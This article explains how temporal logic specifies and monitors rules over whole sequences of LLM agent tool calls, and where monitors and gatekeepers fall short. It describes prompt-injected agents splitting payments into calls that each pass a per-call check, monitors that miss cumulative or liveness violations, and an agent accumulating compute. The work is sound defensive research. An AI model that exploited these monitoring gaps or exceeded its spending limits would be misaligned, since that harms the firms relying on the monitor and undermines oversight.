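# Safety Rules for Whole Action Sequences: Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties and Their Limits

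## Action sequences, traces and linear temporal logic

Temporal logics are formal languages for writing rules about time, such as what must always hold, what must eventually happen, and what must come before what. Computer scientists have used them since the late 1970s to specify programs that run with no planned end, such as operating systems. Researchers now also apply them to AI agents, programs in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action and carries it out through software tools. A series of actions can do harm even when no single action looks wrong, and researchers can use temporal logic to write rules about the whole series.

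A firm uses an office agent that reads mail, keeps a calendar, pays suppliers and deletes files. A check between the agent and the bank allows any payment of up to 5,000 euros. The firm also limits total payments to 20,000 euros a day. If the agent makes five payments of 4,500 euros in one day, each passes the check, but the total of 22,500 euros exceeds the daily limit. No single payment can be identified as the bad one, because any four of the five would have been within the limit.

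The agent may have had legitimate reasons for all five. Or it may have been following instructions that an attacker planted in an email it read. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that attackers can hide such instructions in messages or on web pages, and that an agent that follows them may do damage through a series of tool calls that each look routine. A tool call is the model's request to run one piece of software with given arguments.

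### Events, traces and gatekeepers

An *event* is one recorded step of an agent, such as a tool call with its arguments, result and time. A *trace* is the sequence of events in one run. *Soteria* (2026), a system for planning with formal checks, defines a trace in nearly the same way, as a list of triples containing a tool, the arguments and the returned result. The trace can matter even when the outcome looks the same. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares two runs that end in an identical answer and differ only in their traces, because the agent searched and read files first in one run and retrieved nothing in the other.

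Formulas are built from *atoms*, basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as `pay` ("the agent makes a payment") or `approve` ("a manager grants approval"). A *labelling function* determines from the raw record which atoms are true at each step. Labelling `pay` may be as easy as reading the name of the tool, but labelling `approve` may mean interpreting a sentence in an email, a task that *MENTOR* (2026) gives to a second language model.

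A *trace property* is a set of traces, and a run satisfies the property if its trace is in the set. The daily ceiling, for example, is the set of traces in which no day's payments total more than 20,000 euros. The 5,000-euro limit is also a trace property, but an especially simple one, because one can check each event separately. *Soteria* separates the two kinds of rule by giving each tool a precondition on its inputs and writing specifications as formulas over the whole trace. A run conforms only if it meets both the preconditions and the specifications. The run with five payments in one day violated the specification even though it met every precondition.

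A *monitor* is a procedure that reads a trace as it grows and reports whether a rule is satisfied, violated or undecided. A *gatekeeper* is a component that uses checks or monitors to allow or block each proposed action. The gatekeeper idea comes from proposals for AI with provable guarantees. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed combining a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a programme of the UK's public research funder ARIA, used "gatekeeper" for an AI that keeps an agent within agreed specifications. By May 2026 Ammann (2026), in the programme's new plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, judged timely international consensus on such a workflow less likely and moved money towards verification tools. The gatekeepers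 that developers attach to agents today are much simpler, and most have no model of the world and check only the proposed call.

Even a perfect check of that sort can't settle whether a whole sequence is safe, because two runs can contain the same kinds of acceptable call and differ only in order or number. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* lists three well-known defences that evaluate conditions on tool calls: AgentSpec, Progent and GuardAgent. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce rules, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons. Their systematic search closed in May 2026. Since then, *MENTOR* (October 2026) has placed formulas about tool-call order, written in temporal logic, between the agent and its environment.

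The firm could fix this by having the payment check look up what the agent has already spent today. The check would then depend on earlier actions as well as the current one, which makes it a monitor whose memory is a single number. Someone has to recognize that this number is the right summary of the past. For other rules the right summary is less obvious, and a formal language helps by letting people write the rule first and derive the memory from it.

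### Linear temporal logic

The usual starting point is linear temporal logic (LTL), which states the order in which things happen along one trace. It goes back to Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Until then, proving a program correct mostly meant proving that it halted with the right output, which is useless for an operating system that should never halt. Pnueli reduced correctness to invariance, where something holds throughout the run, and eventuality, where one situation is always followed, sooner or later, by another. To express these, he borrowed from tense logic, which philosophers had built to reason about past and future, and kept just two operators, F for "eventually" and G for "always". For example, G(request → F grant) means that the system eventually grants every request.

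He deliberately left out explicit clock variables, which could express any dependence on time, because he found them too powerful for the purpose. He also left out two kinds of rule that the office agent needs. The first is precedence, such as a rule that if user A asks for a resource before user B does, B should not get it first. The second is quantitative timing, such as whether a response comes within ten milliseconds or ten seconds. Modern LTL can express precedence with the operators "next" and "until", but quantities of time need a further extension.

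An LTL formula combines atoms with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and the temporal operators below. Each formula is true or false at each position of a trace, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1. The classical definition assumes infinite traces, but the traces used here are short, so j and k range only over the positions that exist.

| Formula | Reading | True at position i when |
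|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | position i+1 exists and φ is true there |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some j ≥ i, and φ at every k with i ≤ k < j |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at some j ≥ i |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at every j ≥ i |
| φ W ψ | φ weak until ψ | φ U ψ is true, or G φ is true |
| Y φ | previously φ | i > 1 and φ is true at i−1 |
| φ S ψ | φ since ψ | ψ is true at some j ≤ i, and φ at every k with j < k ≤ i |
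| O φ | once φ | φ is true at some j ≤ i |

"Next" and "until" are enough to define the other future operators. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. The operators "since" and "previously" define the other past operators in the same way. Both "eventually" and "once" include the present moment.

A day with no payments and no approvals violates ¬pay U approve but satisfies ¬pay W approve, because U requires an approval to occur and W does not.

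Operators can also be nested. The formula ¬F(pay ∧ XF(pay ∧ XF(pay ∧ XF(pay ∧ XF pay)))) forbids a fifth payment. If each trace covers one day, this rule and the 5,000-euro limit together keep the day's total within 20,000 euros, but they also block a fifth payment when each payment is only ten euros. LTL has no operation for adding amounts, so running totals require a richer logic.

### "No payment before an approval", step by step

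In future form, the rule "no payment before an approval" is ¬pay W approve. In one trace of five events, the agent reads an invoice, receives an approval, makes a payment, updates the calendar and makes another payment. A second trace is the same except that events 2 and 3 are swapped, so the first payment comes before the approval.

You can evaluate a weak until by hand by unrolling it one event at a time. The formula φ W ψ is true at a position if ψ is true there, or if φ is true there and φ W ψ is true at the next position. The formula is also true if the trace ends with φ true throughout and ψ never true. Event 1 of the first trace has neither an approval nor a payment, so the verdict depends on event 2. There `approve` is true, so the formula is true whatever happens later. On the second trace, the verdict again depends on event 2, where `approve` is false and `pay` is true. This makes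 the formula false, and the approval at event 3 can't change that.

The same rule has a past form, G(pay → O approve), which means that at every event where the agent is paying, there has been an approval. Roşu's *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) uses this pattern for the rule that authentication must precede access to a resource. To evaluate this form, one fills in a table row for each event.

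| Event | First trace | O approve | pay → O approve | Second trace | O approve | pay → O approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads mail | false | true | reads mail | false | true |
| 2 | approval | true | true | payment | false | **false** |
| 3 | payment | true | true | approval | true | true |
| 4 | calendar | true | true | calendar | true | true |
| 5 | payment | true | true | payment | true | true |

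G requires every row to be true, so the single false entry at event 2 makes the second trace fail, even though all later rows are true.

The two forms agree at the first event of every trace, but they can differ at later events. At event 3 of the first trace, the past form is true because the approval at event 2 still counts. The future form is false because it covers only event 3 onwards, where a payment comes before any new approval. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2002), in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, call agreement at the first event *initial equivalence*, which is weaker than agreement at every event. It is enough for comparing specifications, which have to hold from the start of a run, but it does not justify replacing one form with the other inside a larger formula that refers to the past.

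In general, past operators add no expressive power to linear temporal logic. *Once and For All* (Kupferman and Pnueli, 1995) treats this as long known, and *Temporal logic with forgettable past* (Markey, 2022) traces the theorem to Kamp in 1968 and to Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi in 1980. Pnueli's choice to drop the past operators in 1977 therefore did not reduce what the logic could express. He later argued for restoring them for convenience in "The Glory of the Past", a paper with Lichtenstein and Zuck that Reynolds (2000) builds on in *More Past Glories*.

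Translating by hand is still easy to get wrong at the boundaries of a trace. Markey's slides give a past formula and a future formula for the rule that a journal accepts no paper before it is submitted, and present them as initially equivalent. If the acceptance is the first event, the future formula rejects the trace. The past formula checks whether there had been no submission up to the previous event. Event 1 has no previous event, so under the definition in the table above, the past formula allows the acceptance. This case is worth testing because an agent's log can easily begin after the agent has started acting.

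### Why monitors favour the past form

The future form is a claim, made at the first event, about everything still to come. The past form asks at each event about what has already happened, and a monitor has exactly that information. Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, turned this into an algorithm for testing NASA software. It rests on the fact that one can compute every past operator by looking a single step back:

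- O φ is true now if φ is true now, or if O φ was true at the previous event.
- φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous event.

The monitor keeps two bits for each part of the formula, one for the current event and one for the previous event, and doesn't store the trace. At each event it updates the bits from the smallest part upwards and reports a violation if the current bit for the whole formula is 0. The formula pay → O approve has four parts (itself, `pay`, O approve and `approve`), so the monitor needs eight bits however many steps the agent has taken. The G in front needs no extra bits, because the monitor repeats the test at every event. Running time is proportional to the length of the trace times the length of the formula.

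Future formulas can be monitored too, as the unrolling above suggests, and for a rule this simple the work is about the same. Larger future formulas can take more work than past ones. A common way to build a monitor is to compile the formula into a deterministic automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves to exactly one next state on each event. In *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*, Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023) note that for formulas with only past operators, the number of states is at most exponential in the formula's length, a bound that does not hold for future formulas on finite traces. They also prove that some properties with short past formulas have only exponentially long future ones, and that the reverse is true for other properties, so rewriting a future rule in past form can make it exponentially longer.

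The past form also lets a gatekeeper check an action before it happens. The gatekeeper appends the proposed call to the trace, evaluates the formula at that last position, and lets the call through only if the result is true. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that, in its own system, a compliant trace remains compliant after any tool call the system returns. If the system finds no compliant call within a set number of attempts, it returns an error call. By induction, a run that starts in compliance stays in compliance.

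In the first trace above, a single approval covered two payments, which the firm may not have intended. The operators "previously" (Y) and "since" (S) can express a stricter rule, G(pay → Y(¬pay S approve)), which requires an approval before each payment, with no other payment in between. Event 5 of the first trace violates this rule because the payment at event 3 came between it and the approval.

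Old approvals raise a similar problem, since an approval from last year satisfies O approve. Laroussinie and colleagues discuss an alarm with a reset button that should ring only after a problem. Adding "after every reset" in front of the rule does not help, because "once" still counts problems from before the reset. They study an extra operator N, "from now on", which discards everything before the current moment. Proving that a model of a whole system obeys a formula can require memory exponential in the formula's length with N, but only polynomial memory without it. Checking a single recorded trace still takes only polynomial time with N. For the office agent, "since" is enough. If `newday` marks the first event of each day, G(pay → (¬newday S approve)) accepts only approvals from the same day. It still accepts an approval for the wrong invoice, because an atom such as `approve` carries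 no invoice number.

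## Safety, liveness and what a monitor of one run can enforce

"No payment before an approval" and "every payment is eventually followed by a receipt" are both short formulas in LTL, ¬pay W approve and G(pay → F receipt). A monitor can report a violation of the first rule at the event that breaks it, but it can never confirm a violation of the second, because the receipt might still arrive later.

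In 1977, Lamport named safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens, and liveness properties, which require that some "good thing" eventually does. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider defined liveness exactly and proved that every trace property combines a safety property with a liveness property.

### Bad prefixes

The definitions assume, as classical LTL does, that runs are infinite, so a run that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever. A *bad prefix* of a property P is a finite beginning of a trace that cannot be extended to a trace that satisfies P. The notation σ[..i] means the first i events of a trace σ.

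- P is a *safety property* if every trace outside P has a bad prefix. In symbols, for every σ ∉ P there is an i such that σ[..i]β ∉ P for every infinite continuation β.
- P is a *liveness property* if it has no bad prefixes at all. In symbols, for every finite trace α there is an infinite continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

The bad thing in a safety property must be irreparable and happen at an identifiable point. The definition sets no other conditions on it. "First come, first served" is a safety property because serving a later request before an earlier one cannot be undone. The good thing in a liveness property need not happen at any one moment. If a rule requires a process to make progress infinitely often, the good thing is an infinite collection of events.

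The set of all traces is the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property, because a liveness property has no bad prefixes, and a safety property without bad prefixes excludes no traces.

### Splitting a property in two

Let P be any trace property. The proof builds a safety property S and a liveness property L whose intersection is P.

1. Let S contain every trace that has no bad prefix for P. Every trace in P belongs to S, since the trace itself shows that each of its prefixes has a continuation in P.
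2. S is a safety property. A trace outside S has some prefix u that is bad for P. Every other continuation of u has the same prefix, so it is outside S too, which makes u a bad prefix for S.
3. Let L contain the traces in P together with all traces outside S. L is a liveness property. If a finite trace u is bad for P, all its continuations are outside S and so in L. If u is not bad for P, it has a continuation in P, and that continuation is in L.
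4. A trace in both S and L is not outside S, so it can only be in L because it is in P. Every trace in P is in both sets. The intersection is therefore exactly P.

Alpern and Schneider put the argument in topological terms that they credit to Gordon Plotkin, treating safety properties as closed sets and liveness properties as dense sets. The safety half, S, is the smallest safety property that contains P, and it captures everything about P that a finite trace can violate. The liveness half is much less informative, because every property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties if there are at least two different states, as they also prove. Even the safety rule "no payment before an approval" is the intersection of two rules that no finite trace can violate.

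The formula p U q ("p until q") splits into a safety half and a liveness half. A finite trace is bad for p U q exactly when it contains an event where p and q are both false and q has not been true before. The traces that never reach such an event are those that satisfy p W q ("p weak until q"), so p W q is the safety half. The recipe above gives a clumsy set for the liveness half, but the simpler F q ("eventually q") also works, because p U q is equivalent to (p W q) ∧ F q. If p is ¬pay and q is `approve`, an agent that pays too early violates p W q at that payment. An agent that pays nothing and waits forever for an approval violates only F q, and it does not do so at any particular event.

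### Harder cases, and harms that build up

| Rule | Formula | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment before an approval | ¬pay W approve | safety | a payment with no earlier approval completes a bad prefix |
| Every payment is eventually receipted | G(pay → F receipt) | liveness | any finite trace can continue with a receipt and no more payments |
| The agent eventually stops buying compute | F G ¬buy | liveness | any finite trace can continue with no more purchases |
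| No payment until an approval, which must come | ¬pay U approve | neither | it has bad prefixes, but waiting forever violates it without one |

The third rule is a very weak restraint on an agent that is accumulating resources. An agent can buy compute every hour for ten years without violating it, because the rule requires the number of purchases to stay within some limit but doesn't specify the limit. If the firm sets the limit at, say, 100 purchases, the rule becomes a safety property, and the 101st purchase completes a bad prefix. Adding a deadline to the receipt rule also makes it a safety property.

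A harm that builds up slowly can therefore have a bad prefix. In the run with five payments of 4,500 euros, the trace becomes bad at the fifth payment. The bad prefix ends when the violation becomes certain, which may have little to do with its cause. If an attacker's email prompted the first four payments and the fifth is the office rent, a gatekeeper that enforces the daily limit will block the rent. A rule is a safety property if every violation can be recognized at some point in the run, even if the blame is spread over many steps.

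In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) show that checks on single actions miss violations of several policies that are safety properties of a single trace. One such policy is a cumulative limit on what an agent may disclose under a user's consent. In their live test, an agent running an open-weights model broke a consent policy through a combination of permitted actions in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only the user's intent did not measurably reduce the failures, while a guard that checked the combination eliminated them. Their main result concerns violations that can be detected only by comparing two runs, where neither run has a bad prefix on its own.

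Other slow harms have no bad prefix because the rule lets later events make up for earlier ones. Suppose the firm limits the agent to a long-run average of ten purchases a day. After a million purchases on the first day, the agent can still comply by never buying anything again, so this is a liveness property and no finite record violates it. Refunds cause a milder version of the problem. If the firm checks only the balance at closing time, the fifth payment of 4,500 euros does not make a violation certain until the day closes, because a refund may follow. A cumulative harm has a bad prefix only if someone sets a limit and treats crossing it as final.

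### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it watches the steps of one run and halts the run when the next step would violate the policy. Firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems work this way. Such a mechanism has no information about what the program will do later, or about what it would have done in another run. This imposes three conditions on the policy:

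- The policy must judge each run on its own, so it has to be a trace property.
- If a finite run is unacceptable, so is every continuation of it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let it pass through an unacceptable stage in the hope that later steps will repair the damage.
- Every unacceptable run must already be unacceptable after finitely many steps.

Every unacceptable run has a finite unacceptable beginning by the third condition, and that beginning is a bad prefix by the second. Any policy that meets all three conditions is therefore a safety property, and mechanisms of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

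The receipt rule fails the second condition. A run that stops right after a payment is unacceptable, yet the same run with a receipt added is fine. Schneider gives a similar example from online commerce. Once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't make the seller do that, because the seller can stop.

The theorem is about enforcing a policy exactly. A monitor can always enforce a stricter policy. For example, a firm that blocks all payments guarantees that every payment gets a receipt, because no payments are made.

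Halting cannot enforce every safety property, so the converse of the theorem is false. Take the rule that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. It has bad prefixes, but the monitor can't stop time from passing, and halting the program doesn't give anyone the resource. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, halting works. Some safety properties also require memory that grows without limit, such as a rule that compares each new value with the sum of all earlier values. Schneider expected real policies to need only modest storage, which seems right for a daily spending total.

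### Monitors that edit the run

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker replied in 2005 that a monitor can do more than halt. Their *edit automata* sit between the program and the outside world, where they can suppress an action, insert one, or hold an action back and release it later.

Ray (2026) illustrates the difference in *What Can Be Enforced?* with the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The edit automaton holds a proposed payment until the agent proposes the confirmation, then releases both in order. Only compliant traces reach the outside world, because a payment that is never confirmed is never released, and a compliant agent eventually gets all its actions carried out. The rule is not a safety property, so halting alone could not have enforced it.

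The method works for what Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call *renewal* properties, in which an infinite trace is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are. The automaton can release whatever it is holding at each acceptable prefix. It must also be able to compute whether a finite trace is acceptable, and the empty trace must be acceptable so that the automaton can start by releasing nothing.

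Even an edit automaton cannot enforce "The agent eventually stops buying compute." A run in which the agent buys once and never again complies, so the automaton must release that purchase at some point. The agent can then buy again, and the automaton must release that purchase for the same reason. If this repeats forever, the automaton releases infinitely many purchases, which violates the rule.

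In practice, holding an action back must also not disrupt the run. An outgoing email can often wait an hour without trouble, but a payment is harder to delay. If the supplier issues a receipt only after being paid, an automaton that holds the payment until the receipt arrives will wait forever, and it can't insert the supplier's receipt itself.

Ray therefore analyses gates that must decide on each tool call before the call takes irreversible effect, and that may not alter any run that would have complied. Ray proves that these gates enforce exactly the nonempty safety properties whose good and bad prefixes the gate's memory can distinguish. They cannot enforce the confirmation rule, because a gate that lets the payment through can't take it back, and a gate that blocks it may be interfering with a compliant run. Allowing a gate to replace one action with another does not let it enforce any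 more properties.

If the gate evaluates every atom correctly, as the proof assumes, it can enforce a cap on total transfers to each recipient per day. It keeps one counter for each recipient on each day, and allows a transfer only if the counter plus the new amount stays within the cap. Many cumulative limits have this form, so the restriction to safety is less limiting than it might seem. But the gate can't make the agent finish something it has started.

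### Satisfied, violated or undecided

A monitor that only reports is not restricted in the same way, but it still has to judge a whole run from its beginning. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three verdicts. The monitor reports "satisfied" if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. It therefore reports "violated" exactly on bad prefixes and "satisfied" exactly on *good prefixes*. With only two verdicts, it would have to call a rule satisfied or violated even when some continuations would satisfy the rule and others would violate it.

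To build the monitor, the method translates both the formula and its negation into automata that read infinite traces. It then finds the states of each automaton that still have an accepted continuation. If the run so far leaves the formula's automaton with no such state to be in, the verdict is "violated", and if this happens to the negation's automaton, the verdict is "satisfied". In the worst case, the number of states in the monitor is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though on a collection of real specifications it was about the same as the formula's length.

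*Formula progression* is a lighter alternative that rewrites the formula after each event into a formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use it to monitor language-model agents. Write prog(φ) for what remains of φ after the current event:

- An atom becomes true or false, as the labelling function determines.
- X φ becomes φ.
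- F φ becomes prog(φ) ∨ F φ.
- G φ becomes prog(φ) ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ φ U ψ).
- "Not", "and" and "or" stay in place while progression rewrites their parts.

The table below applies these rules to two formulas on a short trace, with R as an abbreviation for G(pay → F receipt).

| Event | What remains of ¬pay U approve | Verdict | What remains of R | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
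| 1. reads invoice | ¬pay U approve | undecided | R | undecided |
| 2. approval | true | satisfied | R | undecided |
| 3. payment | true | satisfied | R ∧ F receipt | undecided |
| 4. receipt | true | satisfied | R | undecided |
| 5. payment | true | satisfied | R ∧ F receipt | undecided |

No monitor can decide R on any trace. Whatever has happened so far, the run can still satisfy R by continuing with a receipt and no more payments, or violate it by continuing with a payment and no more receipts. No monitor can decide F G ¬buy either, for the same kind of reason.

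The remaining formula is still useful because, after event 5, it shows that the agent must still provide a receipt. Alamdari and colleagues point out that people can read this formula and that a developer can add it to the agent's prompt as a reminder. They also compared progression with language models that judged complete logs in three simulated environments. Small models that only labelled the events, combined with progression for the temporal reasoning, matched or beat frontier models that judged the logs directly. The judges were less accurate when the relevant events were further apart and when there were more rules.

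They prove that if the labelling function is perfect, every "violated" or "satisfied" verdict from progression is correct. But progression can return "undecided" when the outcome is already settled. Suppose one of the firm's rules requires the agent to eventually pay every invoice, and another forbids payments after a freeze. An invoice arrives, and a freeze begins before the agent pays it. The remaining formula includes F pay ∧ G ¬pay, which no continuation can satisfy, so the trace is already a bad prefix for the two rules together. A procedure that simplifies only "true" and "false" will not detect this. Monitors that track each rule separately will also miss it, because each rule can still be satisfied on its own. The automaton construction reports the violation at the freeze if it is given both rules as a single formula.

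Bauer and colleagues call a prefix *ugly* if no finite continuation can lead to a "satisfied" or "violated" verdict, and they call a formula *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes. Safety properties are monitorable, and so are formulas such as F approve, where every satisfying trace has a good prefix. The formula ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p is monitorable but belongs to neither group. A run with p alone forever satisfies it and a run with q alone forever violates it, but no finite prefix of either run is enough for a verdict. At every undecided point, however, an event with r would give "satisfied", and an event with none of the three atoms would give "violated". Monitorability ensures only that a verdict remains possible, so a monitor may run forever without reaching one.

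Formulas that fail this test are common. Of 97 usable LTL specifications that other researchers had collected from real projects, 43 produced a single-state monitor that always reports "undecided" (the paper gives 44 elsewhere).

Developers of agents can still use such rules if they distinguish an open obligation from a clean record. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that splits "undecided" into two verdicts, depending on whether the trace would satisfy the rule if it stopped now. While the agent is running, ContrAgent blocks an action only if it would make a violation permanent, so a missing receipt never triggers a block. If the session ends without the receipt, ContrAgent counts the rule as violated. Xiao and colleagues prove that when the environment meets the rule's assumptions, live blocking and grading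 after the session agree on every safety property. The two methods can disagree on the receipt rule, and the failure may appear only in the grading, after the money has been sent.

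## Finite runs and bounded horizons

The convention that a stopped run repeats its last state forever suits atoms that describe a lasting condition, such as "the account is frozen", but an agent's atoms mostly describe actions. If the agent's last action before shutting down is a payment, repeating that state forever would mean an endless series of payments. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, prefer to extend a finished run with endless "end" events at which every other atom is false. They also show that this works only for some formulas.

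Evaluating formulas on the finite trace itself is simpler. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) call the resulting logic LTLf in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. LTLf has the same syntax as LTL, and the table of operators above uses the LTLf definitions.

### What "always eventually" means when a run ends

On an infinite trace, G F p ("always eventually p") requires p to be true infinitely often. On a finite trace, it is equivalent to p being true at the last step. F p must hold at every step, and since nothing follows the last step, p must be true there. If p is true at the last step, then every earlier step has a p still to come. F G p ("eventually always p") is also equivalent to p being true at the last step, because any stretch of p that lasts until the end includes the last step, and the last step alone is such a stretch.

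The rule that the agent eventually stops buying compute, F G ¬buy, becomes very weak on a finite trace, where it requires only that the last event is not a purchase. An agent that buys compute 10,000 times and then sends an email complies. The receipt rule, G(pay → F receipt), remains useful because every payment must have a receipt before the run ends. But a missing receipt becomes a definite violation only at the end of the run, which is why *AgentLTL* leaves such rules to offline checking.

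Some sets of rules can be satisfied by an infinite run but not by a finite one. Suppose every edit needs a later review, every review needs a later edit, no event is both, and the agent makes at least one edit. An infinite run can alternate between the two forever. In a finite run, the last edit or review lacks the later event it needs, so the agent can't finish without breaking a rule. De Giacomo and colleagues use a formula of this form to show that the logics for finite and infinite runs differ.

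### Strong and weak next

The operator X in the table above is *strong next*, so X φ is false at the last event, whatever φ is. *Weak next*, written N φ here, is always true at the last event. *LeanLTL* (2025) describes N φ as equivalent to "X φ, or there is no next event". On infinite traces the two operators are the same.

The choice matters for the stricter approval rule, which requires a separate approval for each payment. Written with future operators, the rule is (¬pay W approve) ∧ G(pay → X(¬pay W approve)). Suppose the agent receives an approval, makes a payment and finishes.

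| Reading | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite, with "end" events added | satisfied | no second payment ever comes |
| Finite, strong next | violated | X is false at the payment, which is the last event |
| Finite, weak next | satisfied | N is true at the last event |

The agent has done nothing wrong, so this rule needs weak next. A rule that every payment must be logged at the next event needs strong next, because if a run ends right after a payment, that payment was never logged.

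De Giacomo and colleagues examined 18 standard patterns from Declare, a language for describing business processes. They reported that only one, which forbids two tasks from directly following each other, gets different verdicts under the finite reading and the reading with "end" events. The approval rule is also among the 18, and their table lists it as unaffected. But the table's formula for it uses strong next, and by their own definitions its verdict changes too, as the example shows.

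### Bounded formulas and their horizon

If an agent runs for months, the firm can't wait until the end to learn of missing receipts, so it can put bounds on the operators. F[a,b] φ means that φ is true at some position from a to b steps ahead, and G[a,b] φ means that φ is true at every position in that range. In the examples below, each position stands for one hour, and `pay` is true if the agent made a payment during that hour.

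A formula is *bounded* if all its temporal operators have finite bounds. Its *horizon* is the furthest step ahead that can matter to its truth. Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025), in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, compute it from the inside out:

- An atom has horizon 0, and "not" leaves the horizon unchanged.
- For "and", "or" and "if … then", take the larger horizon of the two parts.
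- For F[a,b] φ and G[a,b] φ, add b to the horizon of φ.
- For φ U[a,b] ψ, add b to the larger horizon of φ and ψ.

The rule "for the next 24 hours, every payment is receipted within 48 hours" is written G[0,24](pay → F[0,48] receipt). F[0,48] receipt has a horizon of 48 hours. The implication leaves that unchanged, and the outer operator adds 24, so the whole formula has a horizon of 72 hours. A payment in hour 24 can be receipted as late as hour 72.

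Two traces that agree up to the horizon must get the same verdict, because the verdict doesn't depend on anything later. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) uses the same fact for numerical signals. The part of a trace up to the horizon is a bad prefix if the trace violates the bounded formula and a good prefix if the trace satisfies it. A bounded formula and its negation are therefore both safety properties.

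The verdict often comes sooner. If the agent has made no payments by the end of hour 24, the monitor can report "satisfied" then. If the agent pays in hour 0 and no receipt has come by the end of hour 48, the monitor can report "violated". Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, used early verdicts to cut simulations short, which saved 10 to 20 per cent of the time in most of their experiments.

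If the firm wants the 48-hour deadline to apply for as long as the agent runs, it can leave the outer operator unbounded and write G(pay → F[0,48] receipt). This is still a safety property, because a payment whose deadline passes without a receipt completes a bad prefix. But the formula has no finite horizon, so a monitor can't confirm compliance while the run continues.

In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) attributes this shift from liveness towards safety to the fact that time always advances. A monitor that counts the agent's events instead of hours has no such guarantee. If the agent makes a payment and then does nothing, the 48th event never arrives and the deadline never expires.

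### What a bound costs

A bounded formula does not restrict anything after its horizon. The 72-hour rule does not cover a payment made in hour 25. Melani and colleagues consider a finite horizon acceptable if it is long enough for the real situation, such as the flight time of an aircraft. An office agent has no natural end point, and the harm from deleting a backup may appear only months later, when somebody needs it.

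A log that stops before the horizon can satisfy a safety rule automatically. Mission-time LTL, which a NASA team chose for requirements on its Lunar Gateway spacecraft, applies bounded operators to finite traces. Kosaian, Wang and colleagues (2024) formalized its definitions in *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL*. If the trace ends before the interval [a,b] begins, G[a,b] φ is automatically true and F[a,b] φ is false. *Unfolding Continuous Time* (2026) proves the corresponding fact about "always" for continuous signals. A 20-hour log therefore satisfies G[24,48] ¬delete, even if the agent deletes something the next day.

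If the log stops partway through the interval, the verdict can depend on how the rule is worded, because this definition treats all atoms as false at the missing positions. On a 20-hour log of an account that stayed locked throughout, G[0,48] locked is false, but G[0,48] ¬unlocked is true. Most people would consider these the same rule. A firm can avoid the problem by reporting "undecided" unless the log reaches the horizon or the verdict is already certain.

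Long horizons also make some checks expensive. A common way to test whether a set of bounded rules contains a contradiction creates separate variables for each time step, so the work grows with the horizon. Shortening the horizon makes the test cheaper, but it can change the answer. Melani and colleagues give two requirements on an angle in a railway system:

- At every step from 3 to 50, the angle must reach at least 80 at some point between 5 and 20 steps later.
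- Whenever the angle is at least 80 between steps 10 and 60, it must stay below 60 from 20 to 40 steps later.

The "reach 80" and "stay below 60" rules contradict each other. Applied at step 5, the "reach 80" rule requires a high reading between steps 10 and 25. The "stay below 60" rule then requires 21 low readings in a row, which the "reach 80" rule doesn't allow at that stage of the run. If an engineer shortens the range "3 to 50" to "3 to 20", the contradiction disappears, and a signal that is high only at steps 23 and 30 satisfies both rules. The engineer would then wrongly conclude that the original requirements are consistent. Melani and colleagues instead keep the full horizon and skip stretches of time in which no new constraint appears.

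Spending limits are just as easy to distort. Suppose the firm allows 100,000 euros in any 30 days, but its monitor keeps only one day of history. A daily limit of 20,000 euros would let the agent spend 600,000 euros in 30 days. Dividing the 30-day limit by 30 gives about 3,333 euros a day, which would block an ordinary payment of 4,500 euros.

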